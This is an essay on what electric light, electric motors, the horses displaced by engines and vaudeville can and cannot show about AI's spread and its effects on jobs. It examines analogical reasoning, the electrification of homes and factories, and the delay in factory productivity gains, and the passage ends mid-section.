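# Electric light, the horse-manure crisis and vaudeville: what past technologies can and cannot tell us about AI

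## The three stories and what people use them to argue about AI

People compare artificial intelligence (AI) to earlier technologies to argue about how fast AI will spread, what will happen to jobs, and whether anyone can predict such things. Three of the most common stories are about electric light and the electric motor, the horses that cars and tractors replaced, and the stage performers who lost their audiences to film, radio and television.

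Today's AI consists largely of language models, which produce text and computer code, and agents, which use those models to carry out long tasks with little supervision. At the end of 2026, the strongest systems often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics and write most of the code at the leading AI companies. More than a billion people use AI. Developers have only imperfect methods for making it behave as they intend. Much of the argument is about a further stage, advanced AI, meaning systems that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, at or above human level.

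### The usual versions

In the popular story of electricity, Thomas Edison invents the light bulb in 1879 while experts scoff, and the gas lamp disappears within a few years. Factory owners then buy electric motors but gain little from them for decades, until they redesign their plants and output soars. The factory half of the story is more accurate than the lamp half. Edison had many predecessors and rivals, and gas companies kept competing for decades with better gas lamps. The motors' share of the later productivity growth is also less settled than popular versions suggest.

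The horse story is set in the 1890s, when London has some 11,000 horse-drawn cabs and several thousand horse buses, and manure piles up faster than anyone can remove it. Experts calculate that the streets will soon be metres deep in it. Then the motor car arrives and the problem disappears without any plan or policy. Cities did have a serious manure problem, but the most famous quotations about it were invented later, and the usual version leaves out the electric tram, which took over much of the horses' work before cars were common.

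The manure story has a sequel about what happened to the horses. *Lessons for us about AI from the horse apocalypse*, a 2017 blog post by Fabius Maximus, describes ten million American plough horses, most of which "lost their jobs" and many of which became glue or dog food. Short versions like this one tend to leave out how many years the decline took.

Vaudeville was the live variety theatre of North America from about the 1880s to the early 1930s. Film first appeared in its programmes as a novelty act alongside jugglers and comedians. According to the history site Brewminate, film then absorbed vaudeville's performers and comic style, radio borrowed its timing, and television later revived its format of sketches, songs and guest stars. This account covers stars and styles but leaves out the ordinary acts and the pit musicians, and it doesn't make clear which of the new media harmed vaudeville,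 or when.

### Opposite conclusions from the same history

People on both sides of the debate about AI cite history. *What history really tells us about AI's potential*, from the media analysis firm MIDiA Research, calls most of these references "just plain wrong". People draw opposite conclusions even from the accurate ones.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, has been comparing AI with electricity since 2018. *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he called AI "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire" at a town hall that year and repeated the comparison in a television interview in 2023. A smoother wording still circulates, as in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Google CEO Sundar Pichai*, which calls AI "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on". People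 who repeat the comparison tend to leave out the rest of Pichai's point in 2018, which was that fire also kills people and that humanity had to overcome its downsides.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng popularised the slogan "AI is the new electricity" in a 2017 speech. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, got about 37,000 hits when they searched for the exact phrase in January 2020. They think the comparison deserves more careful treatment than it usually gets, and they start from the economists' concept of a general-purpose technology, of which electricity is the standard example. Such a technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and makes further inventions possible. To count as broadly used, it must have many kinds of use as well as many kinds of user. Almost every industry uses screws, but they do not qualify because their only use is to fasten things together.

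The need for further inventions, the last part of the definition, slows the process down. A factory owner who just swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came after owners replaced the system of shafts and belts and gave each machine its own motor, which also required better machine tools. Ding and Dafoe find that electrical inventions also took many decades to spread through armies and navies, and they expect AI to change military power gradually too.

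Michael McKenna reaches a more reassuring version of this conclusion in a Washington Times opinion piece of 13 May 2026. It lists electricity among some fifteen advances, from farming to computers, that people feared and then benefited from, and adds that such innovations "sometimes took a generation or two to really affect things". McKenna argues that all of them must have been beneficial because people would not otherwise have adopted them. This argument is weak, because adoption shows only that a technology benefited the people who adopted it.

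Pichai's comparison is about the size of the change and McKenna's is mostly about its pace, so both could be right. Electrification was slow, but the change it brought was enormous. The Second Thoughts blog post *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* similarly argued in 2025 that AI was unlikely to transform the world within a few years but could eventually do so more thoroughly than the Industrial Revolution did, because it might become the first technology more adaptable than people. When earlier machines took over a job, workers moved to one that no machine could yet do. An AI that learns new work faster than people can retrain would remove that option. People also argue bitterly about whether AI is an ordinary technology at all, as deBoer does in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, which criticizes the blogger Scott Alexander.

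People also use electric light to argue about jobs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, ended his essay "The Intelligence Age" (2024) with the lamplighter, who lit the gas street lamps each evening. Altman writes that nobody today wishes to have that job, and that a lamplighter who saw the present world "would think the prosperity all around him was unimaginable". Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age* replies that there was unimaginable prosperity around the lamplighter at the time, too, but the lamplighter had no access to it. Altman's example is about people a century later and doesn't address what happened to the lamplighters themselves.

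Optimists use the horse story in two ways. In online arguments about automation, some bring up the manure crisis to argue that alarming forecasts fail because somebody invents a way out. Others point to the buggy drivers. The labour economist Harry Holzer, quoted by Ingram in *Is AI like the slide rule*, says that the car put them out of business and then created "enormous new numbers of jobs" in the car industry. McKenna says much the same about transport as a whole.

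The grim use of the horse story focuses on the decline in the number of horses. *Lessons for us about AI from the horse apocalypse* cites that decline as a rebuttal to optimists about technology, and the AI researcher Andy Jones has since written a widely read essay on the same theme. People take the comparison seriously because of AI's breadth. Engines replaced horses in nearly all their work, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describing AI as a "general labor substitute for humans".

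Writers rarely mention vaudeville by name in arguments about AI. They more often cite related examples, such as silent-film actors, theatre musicians and the player piano. In *Technology will take our jobs?*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Letzing (2026) describes Ramon Novarro, a silent-film star whose career survived the arrival of sound because he could sing. Letzing argues more broadly that threatened trades are more resilient than they look, citing the more than 12,000 cinemas still in Europe and a rise of nearly 30% in the number of employed musicians in the European Union between 2021 and 2023. The musician figure is weak evidence because the count starts during the pandemic, when many venues were closed. Letzing concedes that some people fail to adapt, and gives the example of Rod La Rocque, an actor now largely forgotten.

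Musicians at the time saw it differently. In 1929 their American union ran an advertisement in some 600 newspapers, showing a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept. According to TIME, the union's president, Joseph Weber, estimated that sound films had put 10,000 musicians out of work. Weber was campaigning, so his estimate was not neutral, but theatres did dismiss their orchestras. In Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming*, the music theorist Christopher White expects something comparable from AI. White suspects that live performance may become more appealing, but that most jobs in advertising jingles and podcast themes will probably disappear.

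These two uses of the entertainers conflict less than they seem to, because "new work always appears" is about the total number of jobs and "whole trades vanish" is about particular people in particular jobs. The marketing writer Seth Godin makes both points in a short post, *Job churn* (Seth's Blog, 2025), saying that humans have created six billion jobs in Godin's lifetime, while recording and amplification upended the work of live musicians. The film scholar Tomas Elliott told Northeastern Global News (2024) that past upheavals in cinema had less effect in the long run than the panic suggested, but that individual writers may still struggle.

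Altman's remarks are mostly about the total number of jobs. "We always find new jobs," he said in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The computer scientist Cal Newport reports that in 2026 Altman was "delighted" to have been wrong about a "jobs apocalypse". The total can hold up for a century without helping a theatre violinist who lost work in 1929. It could also fall if AI can do the new jobs too.

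### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy starts from a source case, which people know fairly well, and draws a conclusion about a target case, which they know less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the bare form:

1. The source and the target are known to share some features.
2. The source also has another feature, Q.
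3. So the target plausibly has Q as well, or something close to it.

Philosophers call the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. Q belongs to neither because nobody yet knows whether the target has it. The conclusion that the target has Q is at best plausible, and no one has found a general rule for telling how plausible.

Counting similarities is not enough to justify an argument by analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour flock together, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do the same, because the logical similarity has no bearing on flocking. In 1966, Mary Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally connected in the source case with the feature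 being inferred, and that no strong reason rule out the same kind of connection in the target. Paul Bartha's more recent account similarly requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the inferred one, and no critical difference in the target that would break it.

Hesse's requirement is too strict for science in general. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve other properties with electricity in the laboratory. He knew of no cause linking those properties to attraction by pointed metal, but he could test his prediction by experiment. Someone who reasons from the motor car to AI has only one history, which nobody can repeat, and without a known cause it gives them very little basis for conclusions about AI.

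Judged by Bartha's tests, the electricity argument is strong on what happened in factories and weaker on whether the same applies to AI. Factory owners waited decades for their gains because they had to rebuild their plants, so the link between reorganisation and delay is clear for electricity. It is still unclear whether firms must reorganise as much for AI, and whether people must do all the reorganising. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, AI agents can already do some of the corresponding work in software. If they become able to do it in the rest of a business, the need to reorganise would delay the gains from AI less than it delayed those from electricity.

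The horse argument has a different difficulty, which is deciding whom today's worker corresponds to. Holzer and McKenna match the worker with the buggy driver, who could learn to drive a truck. The pessimists match the worker with the horse, which had nothing else to offer once engines pulled more cheaply. Both matches are possible, and we cannot tell which is right from the facts about 1910, because the answer depends on whether AI will leave people with tasks worth paying them for.

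| Source case | Conclusion about AI | What would have to be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | It will be slow and ordinary | Firms must reorganise before AI pays, and only people can do the reorganising |
| Electricity | It will change everything | AI is useful in nearly all kinds of work and keeps improving |
| Manure | The problem will solve itself | A remedy is within reach, and somebody gains by adopting it in time |
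| Horses | Workers can become obsolete | AI becomes cheaper than people at old tasks and new ones alike |
| Performers | New work will appear | Customers go on wanting people, or new tasks arise that AI does badly |
| Performers | Whole trades will vanish | One system can serve the customers of thousands of workers |

An analogy can make a claim more probable, or it can show only that the claim deserves investigation. The fate of the horses is good enough for the second purpose. It shows that a whole class of labour can lose nearly all its economic value while the economy grows, but not how likely that is to happen to people.

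The choice of which past technology to compare with AI biases the conclusion before any of this reasoning starts. A column in the Deccan Herald argues that comparing AI to the steam engine gives a "rose-tinted view" because the engine's harm to workers is a distant memory. The columnist prefers the internet as a comparison, since its harms are still fresh.

### Three levels of forecast

The manure story is mainly about failed prediction, and people often conclude from it that nobody can foresee what a technology will do. This conclusion treats all forecasts alike, though some are much harder than others. An adoption forecast predicts whether a technology will work and how fast it will spread, such as "most families will own a motor car within thirty years". A use forecast predicts what people will do with it, such as "they will drive it to the seaside on Sundays". A consequence forecast predicts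 what else will change because it has spread, such as "shops will leave the town centre". Someone could easily get the adoption forecast right and never think of the consequence.

Claims about AI divide the same way. Newport quotes a February 2026 prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within twelve to eighteen months. That is an adoption forecast, about whether the technology will work. The blog post *Sam Altman's The Intelligence Age* (2024) reproduces a passage from "The Intelligence Age" in which Altman predicts two uses, virtual tutors for children and a personal team of AI experts for everyone. Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, which McKenna quotes at second hand, is about consequences. McKenna's last line combines two levels, saying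 that AI is still some way off and that its arrival "will be a good thing". More than a billion people already use AI, so the first claim now looks wrong, but that doesn't show whether the second is right.

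## The electric light, 1878 to 1930

In 1878 most people in large cities lit their rooms with gas or paraffin. Electric light came mainly from arc lamps, which make a continuous spark between two pieces of carbon. Arc lamps lit the Avenue de l'Opéra in Paris and, by the end of the year, the Holborn Viaduct in London. A single arc could be as bright as 4,000 candles, compared with ten or twenty for a gas flame, which made it too bright for a parlour. Inventors were trying to "subdivide" the electric light, which meant running many small lamps from one generator and switching each on and off separately.

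### Edison's announcement and the gas shares

Edison was 31 and already famous for the phonograph when he claimed to have solved this problem in a few days. In *Edison's Newest Marvel* (New York Sun, 16 September 1878), he promised to light all of lower Manhattan with fifteen or twenty generators and a 500-horsepower engine. The wires would run underground like gas pipes, the lamps would fit on existing gas fixtures, and each house would have a meter. The same wires would also power elevators, sewing machines and ovens. According to the article, light that cost New Yorkers $2.50 to $3 with gas would cost 12 to 15 cents with electricity.

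Edison did not have a working lamp. *Conceiving the System*, from the Thomas A. Edison Papers, explains that he had an idea for a regulator that would stop the glowing metal in the lamp from melting. His staff built dozens of them that autumn. *New Light on Edison's Light*, an Invention & Technology history based on the laboratory's records, reports that every lamp flickered badly, broke or gave too little light.

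The news reached London in early October. On the 7th, *Telegram from George Edward Gouraud to Thomas Alva Edison* reported a panic in gas shares. The Times printed the Sun's description the next day. By the end of that week, many gas shares had fallen by 5 to 10%, according to The Spectator, a London weekly. British investors owned all the gasworks in the United Kingdom and many of those abroad, and had considered them among the safest investments available.

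The Spectator was inclined to believe that Edison had subdivided the light, but not that it would be so cheap. It expected large-scale generation of electricity to be costly and the insulation of underground wires to be very expensive. John Munro recounts in *Heroes of the Telegraph* (1891) that gas shares regained their old value as months passed without a lamp. They lost another 5 to 10% when Edison announced a carbon lamp at the end of 1879, but The Spectator's *Mr. Edison's New Achievement* reported that shareholders were much calmer this time. They had some reason to be, since the gas industry would keep growing for decades.

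### The sceptics and their famous quotations

The best-known sceptic was William Preece, the chief electrician of the British Post Office. In a lecture in early 1879, he called the subdivision of the electric light "an absolute ignis fatuus", a will-o'-the-wisp. Modern writers usually take the line from a 1910 biography of Edison, co-written by Edison's lawyer. The biography places the lecture at the Royal United Service Institution, but the historian van der Kooij, who quotes the biography in *The Invention of the Electric Light*, places it at the Royal Society. Preece had considered the subject carefully enough to publish a paper on it, which Foussereau reviewed for French physicists in *The electric light* in 1879.

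The engineer Paget Higgs is also quoted as writing that "much nonsense has been talked in relation to this subject" and that dividing the current indefinitely would contradict the conservation of energy. Most readers know this quotation, like the first, from the 1910 biography. The attribution is plausible because Higgs's 1879 book, *The Electric Light in Its Practical Application*, has a short chapter on dividing the light.

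In the Journal of Science in February 1879, the journalist Mattieu Williams called electric light a splendid scientific success, and "a complete and hopeless failure" only where cost mattered. The Engineer's *This week in 1882* reprints the full sentence. Williams knew the problem from experience, having helped to promote an incandescent lamp thirty years earlier.

Other experts were less dismissive. In a lecture in January 1879, the physicist John Tyndall described how hard the problem was and said he would rather see it in Edison's hands than in his own.

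The British parliamentary committee of 1879 has a worse reputation than it deserves. Hansard's *Lighting by Electricity* records that the House of Commons asked it whether local authorities should be able to adopt electric lighting schemes, and whether gas companies should be able to supply electric light. Its job was not to decide whether Edison's lamp would work. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, told the committee that electricity could carry the power of waterfalls such as Niagara over hundreds of miles. The House of Commons' *Report from the Select Committee on Lighting by Electricity* went to the printers in June, four months before Edison had a working carbon lamp. The committee opposed letting gas companies supply electric light, and according to Hansard, those companies then had to leave electric lighting out of their parliamentary bills.

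Collectors of bad predictions often claim that this committee called Edison's light "good enough for our transatlantic friends" but unworthy of practical or scientific men. They usually date the verdict to 1878, before the committee existed. Arthur C. Clarke helped make the line famous in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which attributes it to the committee's witnesses. The words may be in the report and its evidence, which fill about 250 pages, but the popular lists give no page or speaker. Contempt for Edison would also be hard to reconcile with *Letter from Lyon Playfair to Thomas Alva Edison* (October 1879), in which the committee's chairman later asked to visit the laboratory before sailing home and see whether the light was ready.

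The same lists quote an Oxford professor called Erasmus Wilson, who supposedly said that electric light would disappear when the Paris Exhibition of 1878 closed. The well-known Erasmus Wilson of the time was a London skin specialist who did not teach at Oxford. This quotation also lacks a traceable source, and neither line is good evidence of what experts believed.

### Why the experts' calculation was sound, and what changed it

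Preece's argument was about how lamps share a generator's output. Suppose the generator has a fixed voltage E, the generator and its main wires have a combined resistance r, and each of n lamps has resistance R. The heat produced in a lamp is the square of the current through it multiplied by its resistance.

If the lamps are in series, one after another on a single loop, the current is E/(r + nR). With many lamps, doubling their number roughly halves the current and cuts the heat in each lamp to about a quarter. The light falls even more, because a cooler lamp gives off a smaller share of its energy as visible light.

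The alternative is to connect the lamps in parallel, so that each has its own path between the two main wires. The heat in each lamp is then E²R/(R + nr)². If R is small compared with nr, doubling the number of lamps again cuts the heat in each to about a quarter. Preece concluded that the light fell with the square of the number of lamps in series and with the cube in parallel. He was right to expect a steep loss for the lamps he knew, because they used carbon rods or short pieces of platinum, which had low resistance.

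If R is much larger than nr, however, the same formula shows that each lamp produces heat of about E²/R, no matter how many others are switched on. A system of small, independent lamps was therefore possible as long as the lamps had high resistance and the generator and wires had low resistance.

High resistance also solved the problem of cost. The table compares two lamps that each use 100 watts, supplied through wires with a resistance of half an ohm.

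| | Low-resistance lamp | High-resistance lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance of the lamp | 1 ohm | 100 ohms |
| Current | 10 amperes | 1 ampere |
| Voltage across the lamp | 10 volts | 100 volts |
| Power used by the lamp | 100 watts | 100 watts |
| Power lost in the wires | 50 watts | 0.5 watts |

A lamp with 100 times the resistance needs only a tenth of the current for the same power. The loss in the wires depends on the square of the current, so it falls 100-fold. The supplier could instead accept the original loss and use wires with a hundredth of the copper. After Edison's lamp appeared, the physicist George Barker calculated that a district needing $100,000 worth of copper for Edison's lamps would have needed about $200 million worth with a low-resistance lamp from 1875.

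Edison had known since November 1877 that high-resistance lamps suited parallel circuits, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers. A year later his assistant Charles Batchelor dismissed a rival design because it would need "enormous large conductors". But they still could not make a high-resistance lamp that worked, because the long, thin platinum spirals that had enough resistance kept breaking when they glowed.

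The solution was carbon in a much better vacuum than earlier inventors could make. On 22 October 1879, Batchelor tested a short piece of carbonised cotton thread with a resistance of about 100 ohms, and it glowed steadily. Electric companies later celebrated 21 October as the day when a lamp burned for forty hours, but Invention & Technology found no evidence of that lamp in the laboratory's records. The English chemist Joseph Swan had already shown a carbon lamp in Newcastle in December 1878, though its thick, low-resistance rod used too much power. Edison's and Swan's British companies merged in 1883.

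Preece mistakenly treated the resistance of existing lamps as a permanent limit. This was understandable in February 1879, because nobody, including Edison, had a high-resistance lamp that lasted. The objection persisted after the evidence no longer supported it. In 1880 a lecturer in the *Chemical news and Journal of physical science* still had to answer a claim made "on very high authority" that dividing the light caused great losses.

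### From Pearl Street to most American homes

Edison's central station on Pearl Street in lower Manhattan began supplying customers on 4 September 1882, almost four years after he had told the Sun that the public would learn of his cheap light within a few weeks. The station started with about 80 customers and 400 lamps, and had about 500 customers and 10,000 lamps by 1884. Companies soon built similar stations in other cities in North America and Europe.

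Outdoor lighting had moved faster. The town of Wabash, Indiana, put four arc lamps on top of its courthouse in March 1880 and expected to save about $800 a year compared with gas, according to van der Kooij. More than 10,000 people came to watch the first lighting.

Homes took far longer. The US Census Bureau's historical statistics give these shares of homes with electricity:

| Year | All US homes | Town and other non-farm homes | Farm homes |
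|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 8% | not available | not available |
| 1920 | 35% | 47% | 2% |
| 1930 | 68% | 85% | 10% |

A third of American homes had electricity 38 years after Pearl Street opened, and about two thirds had it after 48 years. Britain was slower, with about a third of homes connected around 1930.

Cost explains much of the delay. Early customers were mostly businesses and wealthy households, since a family had to pay for wiring as well as expensive current. American households paid an average of about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1902 and about 6 cents in 1930. Lamps also improved, and for the same power a tungsten lamp of the 1920s gave roughly four times as much light as Edison's early carbon lamps. In Britain, the Electric Lighting Act of 1882 gave local authorities the right to buy out private suppliers after 21 years, which discouraged investors. Distance was the main obstacle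 on farms, because a company had to build a long line to reach each new customer.

### How the gas industry survived

Another reason for the delay was that gas lighting improved. The Austrian chemist Carl Auer von Welsbach patented the gas mantle in 1885. He soaked a small fabric hood in metal salts and burned the fabric away, leaving a fragile shell of metal oxides that glowed brightly in a hot flame. The mantle gave several times as much light as an ordinary burner from the same amount of gas. The first mantles were weak and greenish, but in 1891 Welsbach found a better mixture, about 99% thorium oxide and 1% cerium oxide. Gas with a mantle could then compete with electric light on price for many years, and it still lit many British streets in the 1930s.

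Gas companies also found other uses for their product. They rented out cookers and installed coin-operated meters, which brought gas to working-class homes that had never had it. By the 1920s, most of the gas sold in the United States went to cooking, heating and industry.

The Spectator had predicted much of this in January 1880. It argued that electric light would not compete with gas for heating, and that the threat to gas lighting would push gas company directors to find out how many people would use cheaper gas as a fuel. An investor who sold gas shares in the panic of 1878 because they thought gas lighting was doomed would have misjudged the company's prospects, even though they were right about lighting in the very long run.

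### What happened to the lamplighters

Lamplighting, Altman's example of a job nobody misses, disappeared slowly. In April 1907, almost 25 years after Pearl Street opened, New York's lamplighters went on strike and left many of the city's gas street lamps unlit. The city still depended on them because electric lamps had replaced only some of the gas ones.

Electric street lighting created similar work at first. Workers had to replace the burnt carbons in arc lamps and adjust the mechanism, usually every day. Van der Kooij writes that this took "an army of technicians". Later arc lamps enclosed the spark in a small glass tube, which made the carbons last about five times as long. Incandescent street lamps then removed most of the remaining work.

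Lamplighters also lost jobs where streets were still lit by gas. From the early twentieth century, gas companies began replacing them with clockwork timers or with valves that responded to a change in gas pressure. The job was part-time in many towns, so some lamplighters had other work, but there is little good evidence on what they earned after losing their rounds. A few lamplighters still look after London's remaining gas lamps.

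### What the price statistics missed

The benefits of better lighting are easier to measure than the losses, but official price statistics largely missed them. Nordhaus (1994) explained why in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*. A traditional price index tracks the prices of the things people buy to make light, such as candles, gas and electricity. If a new lamp gives twice as much light from the same electricity, light costs half as much, but the index stays the same because the price of electricity hasn't changed.

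Nordhaus, an American economist, instead calculated the price of light itself. He estimated how much light lamps going back to Babylonian times produced from a given amount of fuel, and combined this with the price of the fuel. For the ancient figures, he burned sesame oil in an old lamp and measured its light with a light meter. His unit was the lumen-hour. A lumen is a standard measure of light output, and an ordinary candle gives about 13.

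By this measure, 1,000 lumen-hours cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about an eighth of a cent in 1992, a fall of more than 300-fold. Over the same period, a traditional index of lighting prices rose three- to fivefold. Multiplying the two gives the study's main result, that traditional indexes overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. An average worker had to work more than five hours to buy that much light in 1800 and less than half a second in 1992.

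These figures cover two centuries and include gas, paraffin and fluorescent lamps, so Edison's lamp accounts for only part of the fall. Light is also an extreme case, because few goods have improved so much. Nordhaus chose it because people have wanted the same service throughout history, which makes a long comparison possible. The method leaves out some benefits of electric light, such as being cleaner and less likely to start a fire. If statisticians missed even a small part of similar gains in other goods, real wages grew faster than the official figures show.

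### How well contemporaries predicted the outcome

Edison was right that his system would work but badly wrong about how soon it would be adopted and how cheap it would be. Munro wrote in 1891 that events had confirmed Edison's announcement "in all but the question of cost". Preece and Higgs were wrong about what was possible, although their reasoning was better than Edison's evidence at the time. The Spectator came closest, since it believed in the invention and doubted the price, but its cautious estimate that a revolution in lighting would take "at least two years" was still decades too short.

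Edison's most accurate predictions were about how electricity would be used. As he predicted, people went on to run elevators, sewing machines and cookers from the wires that supplied their lamps. The Spectator had dismissed his promises of power and heat as "dreams, or the careless suggestions of a man of genius". In 1880 the magazine made some good predictions of its own, including electric light on steamers, trains and building sites. Neither Edison's interview nor these articles mentioned anything like the refrigerator, the vacuum cleaner or the radio. By 1930, about 40% of American families had a radio, while fewer than one in ten had an electric refrigerator.

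Predictions about the wider consequences of electric light varied in accuracy. The Spectator worried in 1878 that cheap light would lengthen the working day, because darkness had protected many workers from night work. Factories did later use electric light to run night shifts, though some mills had already done so by gaslight. The magazine also expected gas companies to take over the new business and keep most of the profit, but Parliament's decision in 1879 made that harder. Its forecast for the countryside was worse. In 1880 it thought small groups of houses might soon have light as cheaply as cities, which would remove one difference between village and town. In the United States, electricity widened that difference for half a century.

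Thomson's evidence in 1879 was the best early forecast of the power grid. Edison's system could supply customers only within about a mile of the generator, so a large city needed many stations. In the late 1880s engineers overcame this limit with alternating current, using transformers to raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again for the customer. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, which reduces losses. Edison's high-resistance lamp had also cut losses by reducing the current. By 1896 Niagara was sending power to Buffalo, more than twenty miles away, and Britain began building a national grid in the late 1920s. Edison campaigned against high-voltage alternating current, arguing that it was too dangerous.

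## Electric motors in factories and the delay in productivity

American factories began using electric motors in about 1883, a year after Pearl Street opened, but manufacturing productivity did not begin to grow rapidly until around 1920. Economists have studied this delay because it might explain why computers, and now AI, have been slow to raise productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, while total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital combined, so it rises when a factory produces more with the same workers and equipment.

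### One engine for the whole factory

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a typical factory of 1880, in which a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. The engine or wheel turned metal shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts nearby, and more belts ran from those down to the machines. Belts also carried power upstairs through holes in the floors, which helped fires spread.

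Machines had to stand in rows parallel to a line shaft, even if this meant moving the work back and forth across the building. Owners also built their factories with many floors around the engine, according to History News Network. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and turning them used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or the entire factory.

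### Motors on the old shafts

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way in 1895. The motor let the mill use water power from a dam upriver, but the work inside the building went on as before. Large factories without cheap water power often had no reason to switch, since a big steam engine still cost less to run.

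In the 1890s some manufacturers began using group drive, in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting by 1892. A manager could stop one group while the others kept running, and a breakdown affected only one workshop. Group drive also gave architects more freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central engine.

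Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% saving reduced total costs by less than 1%.

### A motor on every machine

With unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the factory needed no shafts. This saved more energy than group drive but usually cost more to install. A group motor only had to supply the group's average load plus a safety margin, because the machines rarely all needed full power at once. A motor that drove one machine had to meet that machine's highest demand, so the individual motors together needed five to seven times the capacity of a single group motor.

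The main benefit was that owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the factory faster and workers handled them less. Without shafts overhead, cranes could carry heavy parts anywhere in the building, and skylights could let in daylight. Factories no longer needed strong upper walls and ceilings to hold up the shafts, so companies could build light, single-storey plants and extend them easily. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without adding floor area.

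Motors also kept machines at a steadier speed than belts, which slipped. Workers could change the speed without leaving their place to move a belt between pulleys, so they ran more jobs at the best speed.

In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering at Columbia University, reported that factories often produced 20 to 30% more after they switched to electric drive, with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, and his evidence came from manufacturers who had chosen to switch, so the typical gain was probably smaller. But even a 5% gain in output would have been worth more than the fuel savings. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the old system.

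### Why the gains took until the 1920s

The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing, with productivity rescaled so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Between 1919 and 1929, factory output rose by 64% while total working hours fell by 5%. The motor figures include group drive, and nobody collected statistics on how many factories used each system. Devine concludes from engineers' debates, the design of machines and the supply of electricity that unit drive became the main system only after the First World War.

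The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". (A dynamo is an electric generator.) David's main explanation, which the blog post *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes, was that replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. Suppose an old factory spends $80 on labour, materials and power for each unit it makes. A new electric factory would spend only $65, but its owner would also have to recover $20 per unit for the building and machines, for a total of $85. The owner of the old factory makes more money by keeping it, because the money spent on building it can't be recovered either way. Someone building from scratch has to pay for a building in any case, so they will choose the electric design. Electrification then spreads only as fast as companies build new factories.

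Factories also had to wait for toolmakers to adapt their machines to electric motors. Toolmakers had designed the machines for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. A textbook from 1928 still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than direct-current ones, but their speed was hard to vary. They suited factories better once manufacturers used more specialised machines that needed fewer speeds.

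Electricity supply was another obstacle. In 1909, 64% of factory motor capacity ran on electricity that factories generated themselves, which many small firms could not afford to do. Power companies then built large steam turbines and connected their networks, and by 1919 they supplied the electricity for 57% of motor capacity. Engineers also needed time to learn what worked. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer wrote that it was often difficult to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all of a factory's operating conditions.

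Some delay would have occurred even without these obstacles, because a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it is more than halfway through its spread. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, notes that this follows from algebra. In a simple version, the new method saves a share s of inputs, and firms use it for a share D of output. Inputs per unit of output are then 1 − sD, and productivity grows at the rate

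s × (dD/dt) / (1 − sD),

where dD/dt is the speed at which D is rising. If D follows a standard S-shaped curve, it rises fastest when it reaches one half. The bottom of the fraction is still shrinking at that point, so productivity growth peaks slightly later. If the new method saves 25% of inputs, the peak comes when firms use it for about 54% of output. American factories got more than half of their power from motors by 1919, just before productivity surged.

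### How much of the surge came from motors

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. The timing suggests that electric motors caused the surge, but other things changed in the same decade. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) examines the causes in detail.

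Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. David and Wright compare this to yeast making a whole loaf rise, as opposed to mushrooms popping up here and there. A few unrelated inventions in particular industries could not easily have produced such a broad change. Capital productivity also rose most in the industries that electrified most, as one would expect if motors helped companies get more out of their buildings and machines.

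Yet David and Wright conclude that technology alone cannot explain the surge. More than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this migration, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, real hourly wages for industrial workers were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep their workers, and more young people with a high-school education were available. High investment in the 1920s also gave companies the chance to build new plants. Henry Ford had shown other manufacturers how his assembly line worked, and many copied it.

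These changes are hard to separate. Expensive labour gave employers a reason to reorganise, and motors made it easier to do so. Comparing countries helps a little:

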